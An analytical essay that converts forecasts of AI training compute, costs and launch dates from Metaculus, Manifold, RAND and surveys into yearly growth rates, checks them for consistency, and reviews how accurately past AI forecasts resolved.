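Forecasts of compute, costs and launch dates come in different units, which makes them hard to compare. Many of them can be converted into a yearly growth rate:

yearly growth = (later value / earlier value)^(1/years)

As a baseline, the largest training run grew roughly fourfold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26. That is 24 times as much compute after 2.3 years, and 24^(1/2.3) is about 4. Tamay (2022), in *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4*, had asked Metaculus forecasters to predict GPT-4's training compute, and the question resolved at the same 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

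The result depends heavily on the end point. Growth is about fivefold if the period ends with Grok-3 in February 2025, but 2.5-fold if it ends in September 2026, when Grok 4 still topped Epoch AI's list. Growth up to Grok 4's release would be 6.3-fold if its true compute was three times the estimate, and 2.4-fold if it was a third of the estimate.

Epoch AI's own trend is steadier because it uses many models. *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth in training compute at fivefold a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval fourfold to sixfold) and growth in training costs at 3.5-fold. These rates describe the largest runs, which have not always produced the best models. In September 2025 Epoch AI noted that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute, which means compute for those models grew less than 1.6-fold a year over two and a half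 years.

### Growth rates in the forecasts

In October 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' older question about the largest training run was 71.9 million petaFLOPS-days for the question's last date, apparently the end of 2030. That is 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP, which implies 2.1-fold annual growth from GPT-4. Even the upper quartile, 1.1 billion petaFLOPS-days, implied only 2.9-fold annual growth. In November 2025, Metaculus showed a forecast of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on its newer question, without the year it applied to. This equals the estimate for Grok 4, so if the forecast was for the end of 2025, forecasters expected no new record by then.

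The cost question had similar implications in October 2024. Metaculus had medians of $379 million for the most expensive training run of 2024 and $873 million for 2026, while the median for 2030 was at the top of the scale, $1 billion. The 2023 part of the question had resolved at $178 million, so the 2026 median implied that costs would grow 1.7-fold a year. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, had told Fortune (2024) that costs were roughly tripling each year, because compute grew fourfold and efficiency improved 1.3-fold. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, 1.7-fold growth in costs would let compute grow 2.2-fold a year.

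Forecasts from 2025 were higher. By June, 17 traders had bet on Manifold's *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?*, which offered six ranges. Interpolating within the middle range gives a median of about 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP. For a model released in August 2025, that implied training compute had grown 4.2-fold a year since GPT-4.

The Metaculus question on multiples of GPT-4's compute has the longest horizon. In November 2025 its median dates, listed beside Tamay's question, were 31 May 2029 for 10^4 times GPT-4's compute, June 2032 for 10^6 times and March 2034 for 10^8 times.

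| Forecast | Date of forecast | Implied yearly growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: largest run by the end of 2030 | October 2024 | 2.1-fold |
| Metaculus: costliest run of 2026 | October 2024 | 2.2-fold |
| Manifold: GPT-5's compute | June 2025 | 4.2-fold |
| Metaculus: 10^4 times GPT-4 | November 2025 | 4.4-fold |
| Metaculus: 10^6 times GPT-4 | November 2025 | 4.5-fold |
| Metaculus: 10^8 times GPT-4 | November 2025 | 5.3-fold |

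These medians implied that growth would continue. The October 2024 medians implied that it would slow to less than half the rate Epoch AI had measured, while those from a year later implied that the rate would roughly hold. Forecasters did not necessarily change their minds, since different people answered different questions.

Threshold questions are harder to convert into growth rates. The RAND Forecasting Initiative set a threshold of 10^27 FLOP and a deadline of 31 May 2027. The threshold is only double Grok 4's training compute, and the deadline falls almost two years after Grok 4's release, so growth of 1.44-fold a year would be enough. The initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gives the consensus on 27 January 2026 as 86% for an American developer and 56% for any other, up from 81% and 55% six weeks earlier.

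An 86% chance of at least 1.44-fold growth is consistent with both a sharp slowdown and an unbroken trend, depending on how uncertain forecasters were. If their beliefs about yearly growth follow a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of 1.5, the 86% implies median growth of 2.2-fold. If the standard deviation is a factor of 3, the median is 4.7-fold. Both estimates ignore the risk that a run goes unreported. A higher threshold would have separated the two cases better. For example, one option in a Manifold market for 2026 requires Epoch AI to estimate that a run used more than 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Reaching that by the end of the year takes growth of 4.7-fold a year from Grok 4, which is almost exactly the trend.

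Forecasts for two compute thresholds in the same country can also give a rough growth rate. In April 2025, Manifold traders gave a 52% chance that a training run in China would exceed 10^26 FLOP before 2026 and a 44% chance that one would exceed 10^27 before 2028. The median dates were therefore just before the end of 2025 and some time after the end of 2027. A tenfold increase over more than two years means growth of less than 3.2-fold a year. Traders seem to have expected Chinese runs to grow more slowly than the worldwide record, which is plausible given American controls on chip exports.

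### Projected model counts

For another comparison, Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, assuming that the largest training run would keep growing 4.6-fold a year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* used growth of 4.1-fold and projected 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Both projections start from the same Epoch AI dataset, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

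Epoch AI also modelled a conservative scenario in which progress disappoints, companies finish the data centres already under construction, and spending on the largest data centre levels off at $30 billion. That scenario still has 61 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, because smaller developers reach a threshold that the leaders passed years before. A question about the number of models above 10^26 FLOP could therefore resolve at a high number even after the largest training runs had stopped growing.

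The date of the first model above 10^28 FLOP depends more on how fast the largest training runs grow. Epoch AI's aggressive scenario puts it in 2027, the median scenario in 2028 and the conservative one in 2029. A line from Grok 4's training compute to Metaculus' median date for a model with 10^4 times GPT-4's compute passes 10^28 FLOP in mid-2027, which puts the Metaculus forecasters at the faster end of Epoch AI's range.

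### Compute, scores and launches together

In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected GPT-6 in the first half of 2027 and gave a 14% chance to a FrontierMath score above 85% before 2026. Earlier that year, they had put the chance of a plateau in the next generation below 10%. If the compute used in the largest training run grew 4.6-fold a year, it would reach about 6 × 10^27 FLOP by March 2027. That is 300 times GPT-4's compute, whereas two generations used to bring a 10,000-fold increase. The forecasts could therefore all be right if compute grows steadily, GPT-6 uses much less of it than the old pattern would suggest, and mathematics scores rise without a sudden jump.

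The forecasts of different quantities are consistent with each other mainly because none of them restricts the others much. A GPT-6 release in early 2027, for example, would have been just as compatible with training compute doubling each year. Questions that share a unit are a stricter test of consistency, and the forecasts on those questions contradict each other.

The October 2024 median for the end of 2030 was 6.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Interpolating between the November 2025 medians gives about 2.3 × 10^30 for the same date, nearly 400 times as much. The compute forecasts also don't match the range of the cost question. Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million and finds that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. On those figures, the run that Metaculus forecasters expected in May 2029 would cost about $45 billion, but the scale for the costliest run of 2030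 ends at $1 billion.

Another question is how much larger the biggest model from non-authoritarian countries will be than the biggest from authoritarian ones on 1 January 2030. In November 2025, the median forecast among 24 Metaculus users was a difference of 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about a twentieth of Grok 4's compute. On the timetable for multiples of GPT-4, the largest run by 2030 would be around 5 × 10^29 FLOP. For both forecasts to be right, the largest runs from the two groups of countries would have to differ by only about one part in 20,000. It is much more likely that the forecasters on this question had not thought about how large runs would be in 2030, or had not updated their answers.

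The timetable also speeds up oddly at the end. Compute grows roughly 4.5-fold a year until June 2032, then about 14-fold a year, for a 100-fold increase by March 2034. By the same cost calculation, the 2034 run would cost some $66 trillion, more than half of what the world economy now produces in a year. Some forecasters may expect AI to cause explosive economic growth that makes such a run affordable. But with only 21 forecasters, a few very early dates could have moved the median.

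### Ceilings, small crowds and distant deadlines

The $1 billion limit on the cost question hid the upper tail of the forecasts and excluded the trend that Epoch AI was publishing at the time. Costs that tripled every year from $178 million in 2023 would have passed $1 billion in the middle of 2025 and reached $4.8 billion in 2026. People also often take a scale as a hint about which answers are reasonable, so the $873 million median was probably lower than what forecasters believed.

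A question on the largest cluster used to train an AI model had the same fault. In November 2025 it appeared beside Barnett's (2022) Metaculus question, *If GPT-4 is announced before 2025, how many petaFLOPs will be used*, and showed 200,000 for 2024 and "more than 300,000" for 2025. The 2025 answer would have looked the same whether growth was 1.5-fold or 15-fold.

Barnett's question also shows how much small crowds can differ, even when they estimate the same quantity on the same site. Its 24 forecasters had a final median of 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP for GPT-4, while the 43 on Tamay's question had a median of 1.3 × 10^25, which is 3.3 times as high. An error that large at one end of a two-year interval changes the implied annual growth rate by a factor of 1.8.

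Forecasts from fewer than ten people are close to meaningless. Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%* asks how large the largest training run will be before gross world product (GWP), the output of the whole world economy, grows by more than 30% in a year. In June 2026 its eight forecasters had a median of 5.5 × 10^30 FLOP, and the middle half of their forecast ran from 4.1 × 10^28 to 1.1 × 10^39, so the top of that range was nearly 30 billion times the bottom. A month later, Metaculus' *How many FLOP will be used in the largest ML training run* showed that the median had fallen by almost two-thirds, to 1.9 × 10^30, after a ninth forecaster joined.

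Distant deadlines make this worse, because forecasters have little reason to return. Metaculus schedules the final resolution of its question on the largest training run, measured in FLOP, for April 2124. By default, it withdraws forecasts after 10% of a question's lifetime, but that is ten years for a question open from 2022 to 2123. If the rule applies to the page as a whole, a forecast made before GPT-4 could still count in 2032. Metaculus also gives newer forecasts more weight, but this helps only if people keep making them.

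Play-money markets can overstate small probabilities. In April 2025, Manifold showed a 9% chance of a training run above 10^28 FLOP before 2026. Such a run would have used more than twenty times the compute of Grok-3's, the largest known at the time. At 40% utilisation, it would have needed about 1.2 million H100 chips running continuously from April until the end of the year. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total at the start of 2025.

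Traders had little to gain by correcting the price. Someone who thought the true chance was 1% could pay 0.91 mana for a NO share worth 0.99 on average, an expected profit of 9%. But the mana would be tied up until the market resolved, and the trader might double it in a week in a busier market. Manifold says that its prices are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. An error of that size is much larger relative to a price of 9% than to a price of 50%.

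Small probabilities left on very high compute ranges have a large effect on the mean. In Noa Nabeshima's market on the best open-weight model of July 2025, the five traders had left 1.2% on 10^29 FLOP or more. That 1.2% adds at least 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP to the expected value, more than twice Grok-3's compute. The 33% on the most popular range, from 3 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, adds at most 3.3 × 10^25. The growth rates here use medians because they avoid this problem.

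### Knowledge or an extended line

The forecasters' agreement that growth would continue is evidence about scaling if they had their own information about chip orders, budgets and the returns on larger runs. If they only extended Epoch AI's growth rate, their forecast might still be right, but it would add nothing for a reader who had already seen Epoch AI's chart.

Anyone could have produced most of the November 2025 timetable with a calculator. Starting from Grok 4 and applying Epoch AI's two published rates gives these dates:

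| Compute, relative to GPT-4 | Metaculus median | Growth of 4.6-fold a year | Growth of fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 times | 31 May 2029 | June 2029 | April 2029 |
| 10^6 times | June 2032 | July 2032 | February 2032 |
| 10^8 times | March 2034 | July 2035 | End of 2034 |

The first two medians fall between the dates from the two trend lines. This could be a coincidence, or the forecasters could have considered everything and judged the trend the best guess. But at least one trader on Manifold explicitly extrapolated from the trend. Commenting on the market about GPT-5's compute, the trader took Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, noted that compute doubled about every five months, assumed that GPT-5 would follow four to seven months later, and arrived at 10^27 FLOP.

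The platforms also draw on each other and on the same few sources. A trader in Jacob Pfau's Manifold market on fine-tuning cited Metaculus' median for training costs as evidence. The background text of the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question gives forecasters two published doubling times for training compute and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

Adding more forecasters doesn't remove an error that all of them share. Suppose the published line is typically wrong by a factor of 3 for some future year, and each of 21 forecasters starts from it and adds an independent error of the same typical size. Averaging their answers on a logarithmic scale reduces the independent errors to a factor of about 1.3. The error in the line remains, so the average is still typically wrong by a factor of about 3.1.

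Suppose there is a 95% chance that forecasters would predict continued growth if scaling had years left, and a 90% chance if it were about to stall, because they would extrapolate the trend in either case. Their prediction then has a likelihood ratio of 1.06, so it should raise someone's confidence that scaling has years left from 50% to 51%.

Forecasters with their own information would probably have predicted a slowdown at some point, because Epoch AI itself had published reasons to expect one. Its *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of past growth to longer training runs, and runs much longer than a year are unlikely. Without further lengthening, growth would fall to roughly threefold a year unless companies added chips faster. The run that forecasters expected in May 2029 would occupy about 17 million H100 chips for a year at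 40% utilisation. Meta's Hyperion, a planned site more than twice the size of the largest one now known, should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028.

These limits don't rule the forecast out. A company can split a training run between sites, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that spending on compute was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If chips keep improving at the same rate, that would buy Anthropic about 6 times as much computing power each year and OpenAI about 4.5 times as much. Still, the only large change the forecasters expect in the pace of growth is, surprisingly, an increase after 2032.

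Forecasters do not always extend the trend line, so their forecasts can contain judgements, accurate or not, that a reader could not get from the trend alone. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record. Rose Hadshar and the institute later compared the answers with Epoch AI's assumptions. The superforecasters expected the largest experiment of 2024 to cost $35 million, and their answers implied that spending would then grow by only 6–11% a year, while Epoch AI's range was 34–91%. One team wrote that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another thought that a shortage of data would keep GPT-4 from being much larger than Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022.

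The RAND consensus may also contain some independent judgement. In autumn 2025 Josh You expected no new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027, which would leave at most five months before the deadline. Given that forecast, the forecasters' 86% was rather confident. They may have expected reinforcement learning to make up the difference, since the question counts all training compute, or they may have thought Josh You's forecast too cautious.

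In the same months, Epoch AI reported that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which gave Metaculus forecasters a chance to show independent judgement. Forecasters following the question closely might have moved their dates considerably. The median for Metaculus' *When will an AI model trained with the following orders of magnitude* (2024) was 22 May 2029 in August, and by November it had moved by nine days. The forecasters may have agreed with Epoch AI that the pause was temporary, but with 21 people and a deadline years away, it is at least as likely that hardly anyone had looked at the question again.

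## How the forecasts compared with what happened

Many of the compute forecasts in the last section won't resolve until the 2030s, so nobody knows yet how accurate they are. But several studies have checked forecasts on older questions about AI progress that have resolved. Most of the evidence about platforms comes from Metaculus. The rest comes from a paid contest, a tournament and a survey, whose participants differed considerably from a platform's usual forecasters.

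### Yes-or-no questions on Metaculus

Metaculus ran an early forecasting tournament with the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks AI, between December 2018 and December 2019. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports that the organisers wrote 100 questions, based on interviews about what policymakers would want to know, and collected 2,700 predictions. On the questions that had resolved by then, the community's Brier score was 0.146, the same as a forecaster would get by putting 62% on the right answer every time. Many questions were still open, though, and those that resolve within a year may be easier than the rest.

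In 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, reviewed all 259 AI questions on Metaculus, including unresolved ones. Dillon used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life, because the answer is often obvious by the end. The Brier score for yes/no questions was 0.2027, the same as putting 55% on the right answer every time. Perfectly calibrated forecasters, whose 30% forecasts come true 30% of the time and so on, would have expected 0.2032 with the same probabilities, which suggests that the community judged its own uncertainty well.

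The community did lean towards YES, however. Dillon had 41 resolved questions on whether a development would happen by a deadline. The forecasts implied that about 17 would resolve YES, and 11 did. If the forecasts were right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer was 2.5%. AI questions are seldom independent, so the true chance was higher. The calculated chance also rose to 25% when Dillon used the lower quartile of the forecasts instead of the median. Someone who knew the final share of YES resolutions and answered 27% (11/41) every time would have scored about 0.196, slightly better than the community.

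Critics later called Metaculus' AI forecasts "near chance", citing a Brier score of 0.237. In a reply, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* (Metaculus, May 2023), staff members Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred argued that this score came from a small subset of the questions. On all 64 resolved yes/no questions about AI, the community prediction scored 0.207. The "Metaculus Prediction", which gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result further from 50%, scored 0.182. Metaculus was judging its own forecasts, but its 0.207 is close to Dillon's independent figure.

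Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) reports that Vasco Grilo calculated a Brier score of 0.160 for Metaculus' AI forecasts, against 0.248 for guesses based on little more than how often earlier questions had resolved YES. Such figures can differ because analysts include different questions, combine forecasts differently or read the forecasts at different points in a question's life. In one set of Metaculus data, the community's score on AI questions was 0.198 at resolution but 0.254 a year earlier, which is no better than always answering 50%, although only 13 questions had a forecast that old.

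There is less evidence about the other platforms. Astral Codex Ten also describes Nikos Bosse's comparison of 64 questions that appeared on both Metaculus and Manifold. The mean Brier scores were 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold, and Metaculus did better on 48 of the questions. Bosse did not control for the number of forecasters, and many more people used Metaculus, so the difference may be due more to the number of forecasters than to any advantage of stated probabilities over trading.

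### Numeric forecasts

Dillon also examined 16 numeric questions relevant to how fast or how safely AI was developing. Eight resolved on the faster or less safe side of the forecast and eight on the other side. Only two of the 16 answers fell inside the middle half of the forecast, where about eight should have been. If the forecasts had been calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or fewer would have been about 0.2%.

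Both of those questions were about how many papers researchers would publish on a topic in a year, which usually follows a steady trend. Some of the other forecasts failed for reasons that had little to do with what AI could do. In one case, nobody seemed to have attempted the task. In another, researchers had met the technical requirement but hadn't submitted the result to a journal, which the rules also required. A third forecast was wrong because cryptocurrency miners pushed up the price of graphics chips.

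In Metaculus' 2023 review, the community did better on numeric and date questions than on yes/no questions. The review scores 88 numeric and date questions with the continuous ranked probability score, which is the average Brier score over every yes/no question of the form "Will the answer be below x?" The community scored 0.096, which is 44% lower than the 0.172 a forecaster would have scored by spreading probability evenly over each question's range. On yes/no questions, the community's error was only 17% lower than that of always answering 50%.

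The two reviews are compatible because a crowd can be roughly right about a number and still much too sure of it. An even spread over the whole range is easy to beat, and this score penalizes overconfidence only mildly. Replying to a reader, a member of Mühlbacher's team acknowledged that the community had been overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst. The ranges in Metaculus forecasts of training compute are probably too narrow.

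### Date questions that resolve early

Accuracy is especially hard to judge for questions about when something will happen. Suppose forecasters are perfectly calibrated on 40 questions, and each event is equally likely to happen at any time in the next 20 years, so the median forecast for each is ten years away. After three years, about six of the events will have happened, all of them at least seven years before the median. Someone who looked only at those resolved questions, and not at the 34 still open, would wrongly conclude that the forecasters had badly underestimated the pace of events.

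Dillon's data showed the same pattern. Seven of the 41 date questions had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast, including five before the 25th percentile of the forecast. To remove the selection effect, Dillon checked the probability the community had given to each of the 41 questions resolving by the time of the review.

| Forecast chance of resolving by the review | Questions | Resolved |
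|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 30 | 3 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |

For the eleven questions with a chance of 25% or more, the forecasts implied at least 5.75 YES resolutions (4 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.75), but there were four. This is weak evidence that events were arriving later than forecast, although the same data had seemed to show them arriving early. It is weak because commenters thought that one of the open questions in the bottom row should already have resolved YES. The top row is too coarse to help, since it groups questions at 1% with those at 20%.

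This selection effect also applies to more recent questions. GPT-6 came out months before the Metaculus median and already counts as early, but a model that forecasters expected in the same month and that hasn't appeared yet does not count as late. Threshold questions have a milder form of the problem because they can resolve YES at any time but usually resolve NO only at the deadline. The bias disappears if researchers choose the questions in advance and wait for all the deadlines to pass.

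### Benchmark scores from 2021 to 2025

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with prizes of $5,000 per question. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the first results. On MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests, the forecast was 12.7% and the best score was 50.3%. On MMLU, the forecast was 57.1% and the best score was about 68%. Recognition of actions in videos also improved somewhat faster than expected, but recognition of images altered to fool the model improved more slowly than expected.

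The 50.3% score on MATH came out on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high if the deadline had been one day earlier. The contest would have been much weaker evidence that people underestimate AI.

Hypermind's software limited how wide a forecast could be, which explains some of the overconfidence but not the surprise. Steinhardt had separately paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and an interest in AI. That forecast, which had no such limit, put a score of 50.3% at around the 75th percentile for 2026. Models reached that score in 2022.

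The next year's forecasts were better. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several sets of forecasts for June 2023, including Steinhardt's own from July 2022. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and the best MMLU score was at the 66th. Metaculus' crowd did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had another month of information, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Their MATH forecast was narrower but included the result, so Metaculus' advantage over Hypermind comes mostly from the MMLU question.

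Steinhardt attributed the gain on MMLU mainly to scaling, since GPT-4 set the record without fine-tuning for the test. The record on MATH rose by 18 points. Based on Steinhardt's earlier reasoning, about six of those should have come from a larger and better-trained model. Training the model on its own step-by-step solutions probably supplied much of the rest. An accurate forecast of the MATH score therefore depended only partly on predicting the effects of scaling.

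The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the source of the superforecasters' spending estimates in the last section, asked about longer periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the results AI achieved.

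| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts put two to four times as much probability on each of the four results. Together, the results favour the experts' view of AI by closer to about 3 to 1 than the roughly 65 to 1 obtained by multiplying the four ratios. Multiplying them would treat the results as independent, but the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four.

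Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. General pessimism about technology therefore doesn't explain why both groups underestimated AI.

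AI Digest opened its survey for 2025 at the end of 2024, when the surprises on MATH and MMLU were already well known. The 421 respondents were mostly readers of AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior, since most of the 73% who reported some experience in AI had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table compares the respondents' median forecasts with the results. The last column covers the roughly one-third of respondents who also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer.

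| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

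These forecasts were good on the whole, even allowing for the trouble the survey's organisers had in resolving the RE-Bench and OSWorld questions. The largest miss was on Cybench. Many respondents had expected laboratories to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would invite scrutiny.

The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was very close to the actual result because it combined two groups whose errors were in opposite directions. OpenAI announced o3's result while the survey was open. Epoch AI reports that the median was about 30% too low among forecasts made before the announcement and about 10% too high among those made after it.

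The ranges also did well, and on average 81% of them contained the result. But everyone was forecasting the same five results, so this is much closer to five observations than to several hundred. If one more benchmark had surprised people, the average could easily have fallen well below 80%.

### Spending, compute and revenue

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament did worse on spending than on any of the benchmarks, and the spending question is more closely related to scaling. It asked about the cost of computing in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. The experts' median forecast was $60 million, and the superforecasters' was $35 million. Metaculus' question on the costliest training run of 2023 resolved at $178 million, so spending had far exceeded both forecasts a year before their deadline.

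The errors would have grown with time. The experts' answers implied that spending would rise by 5.7–19.5% a year. Even at 19.5%, $60 million in 2024 would grow to only about $175 million in 2030, slightly less than the figure for 2023. Some of the participants' reasons that Hadshar quotes amount to predicting a scaling wall. One team wrote that a shortage of text might mean that "text-oriented systems are hitting a wall". It also reported a suggestion that the recent spending had been "just researchers showing off". Other forecasters expected fast scaling to continue until it reached the limits of technology companies' budgets.

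Metaculus' forecasts of training compute have a mixed record. On its question about the largest training run, Metaculus shows a median of 16,980 petaFLOPS-days for the first date, with an interquartile range of 7,718 to 37,330. The corrected answer was 13,500, so the median was 26% too high. The final medians on the two questions about GPT-4's compute were too low, by factors of 1.6 and 5.4. Three forecasts are far too few for a Brier score or similar measure, but they are among the few Metaculus compute forecasts that anyone can check.

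Revenue was the AI 2025 survey's largest error. The median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) by the end of 2025, but they reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave $4.7 billion as the starting point, using an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The low starting figure and the underestimate of growth contributed about equally to the error. The starting figure was too low by a factor of 1.4, and revenue then grew 4.8-fold, 1.4 times the 3.4-fold growth that the median forecast implied.

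Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made nearly the same mistake. In a review on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports having predicted revenue of about $17 billion by roughly tripling the starting figure, and having overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. Only 58% of the respondents' 80% ranges contained the actual revenue.

Forecasters did no better on the survey's questions about OpenAI's risk ratings. Three of these questions resolved, all YES, and their median forecasts were 60%, 30% and 65%. Those forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Forecasters had underestimated how much models could help a non-expert with biological or chemical weapons.

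AI Futures Project has also checked the predictions in its AI 2027 scenario, from April 2025, which describes AI automating its own research and becoming superhuman within about three years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. The predicted score on SWE-bench Verified was 85% by the middle of 2025, and the best model scored 74.5%.

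The 65% figure comes from combining categories of prediction. Treating the individual predictions equally instead gives an average of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 were about compute, which mostly grew on schedule. The largest training run may have been the exception. AI Futures Project guesses that no company had gone beyond GPT-4.5, while Epoch AI's estimates put Grok 3 and Grok 4 well above it. Until estimators agree on which run was largest, nobody can confidently grade a prediction about its size.

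### The 2026 survey so far

AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes a second survey, which closed on 25 January 2026. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, how much AI speeds up research and what the public thinks of AI. Most of the answers depend on figures for the end of December, so there is no overall result yet. But GPT-6 Astra scored about 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 in September, so forecasts well below that already look too low, provided the organisers accept the corrected version of the test.

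In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's own median forecast for the longest METR time horizon by the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15, starting from just under five hours. In November METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours. Cotra also expected a score of about 80% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 by the end of the year, and Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% by June. Both results are above the forecast with weeks still to go. But the size of the error is not very informative, because METR had introduced harder tasks by then, as Cotra expected it would need to, and Epoch AI had corrected two-fifths of its FrontierMath problems. Cotra forecast revenue of $110 billion, with a 20th percentile of $60 billion and an 80th of $300 billion, and the outcome depends on the companies' December figures.

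### Why the studies point in different directions

Dillon found that forecasters had expected too much progress. Forecasters in the tournament expected too little, while those in the 2025 survey were about right on benchmarks. The studies covered different kinds of forecast.

| Forecasts | Kind | Typical horizon | Progress expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus and the AI Index, 2018–2019 | Tournament on a platform | Not reported | Not reported |
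| Metaculus questions in Dillon's review | Platform | 77 days (median, yes/no questions) | Too much |
| Steinhardt's contest, for June 2022 | Paid forecasters | About 10 months | Too little on three of four benchmarks |
| Metaculus crowd, for June 2023 | Platform | 11 months | About right on two benchmarks |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Tournament | Two to three years | Too little |
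| AI Digest's survey for 2025 | Open survey | One year | About right on benchmarks, too little on revenue |
| AI 2027 | Scenario | Less than a year | Somewhat too much |

The forecast horizon probably explains a lot. Suppose some measure of AI improves by 10% a month and forecasters expect 5%. After 77 days it will have grown by about 27% instead of 13%, a difference that may not change the answer to any yes/no question. After 30 months it will have grown 17-fold instead of fourfold. The answer to a 77-day question is more likely to depend on whether anyone attempts the task and publishes in time, and forecasters can easily overestimate the chance of that. The same person could therefore lean too far towards YES on short questions and still badly underestimate two years of progress.

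The year of a forecast matters because forecasters learn from earlier misses. Participants in the 2022 tournament finished a month before ChatGPT came out. Some already knew about the MATH result, and Steinhardt quotes one who took it "as a warning to not underestimate future progress". By the end of 2024, many more people had learned the same lesson from GPT-4, and the response to o3 suggests that some of them then overcorrected.

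The forecasters also started with different beliefs. People who read an AI newsletter and expect human-level machines by 2030 will give higher forecasts than generalists. Their accuracy in 2025 may show that they understood AI better, or only that an optimistic group did well in a year of fast progress. The tournament somewhat supports the first explanation, because its AI experts came closer than its superforecasters on all four AI results. But Hypermind's forecasters were generalists too, and Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse than they did in 2022.

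The choice of questions can also change the result. If Steinhardt had asked only about altered images, the contest results would have shown that forecasters expected too much progress. No fixed correction, such as moving every AI forecast a year earlier, would have improved the forecasts in all these studies.

### How far the results carry over

Metaculus' overall AI scores combine questions about capabilities with questions about laws, company strategy, export bans and the popularity of research fields, so a good overall score is weak evidence of accuracy on the scaling questions. Mühlbacher and colleagues say that a good record across all these subjects does not guarantee accuracy on a particular AI question. None of these studies scores Polymarket's AI markets, and only Bosse's comparison includes Manifold.

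Survey results don't necessarily apply to platforms, because people answer a survey once but can keep updating a platform forecast. A fair comparison therefore uses forecasts made at about the same time. The survey's FrontierMath question also ran on Metaculus, where 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7% in February 2025. The result was 40.7%, and the survey's 353 respondents came much closer to it, even counting only answers given after o3. Metaculus' better results in other studies, such as Steinhardt's, are therefore little reason to trust a Metaculus question with few forecasters.

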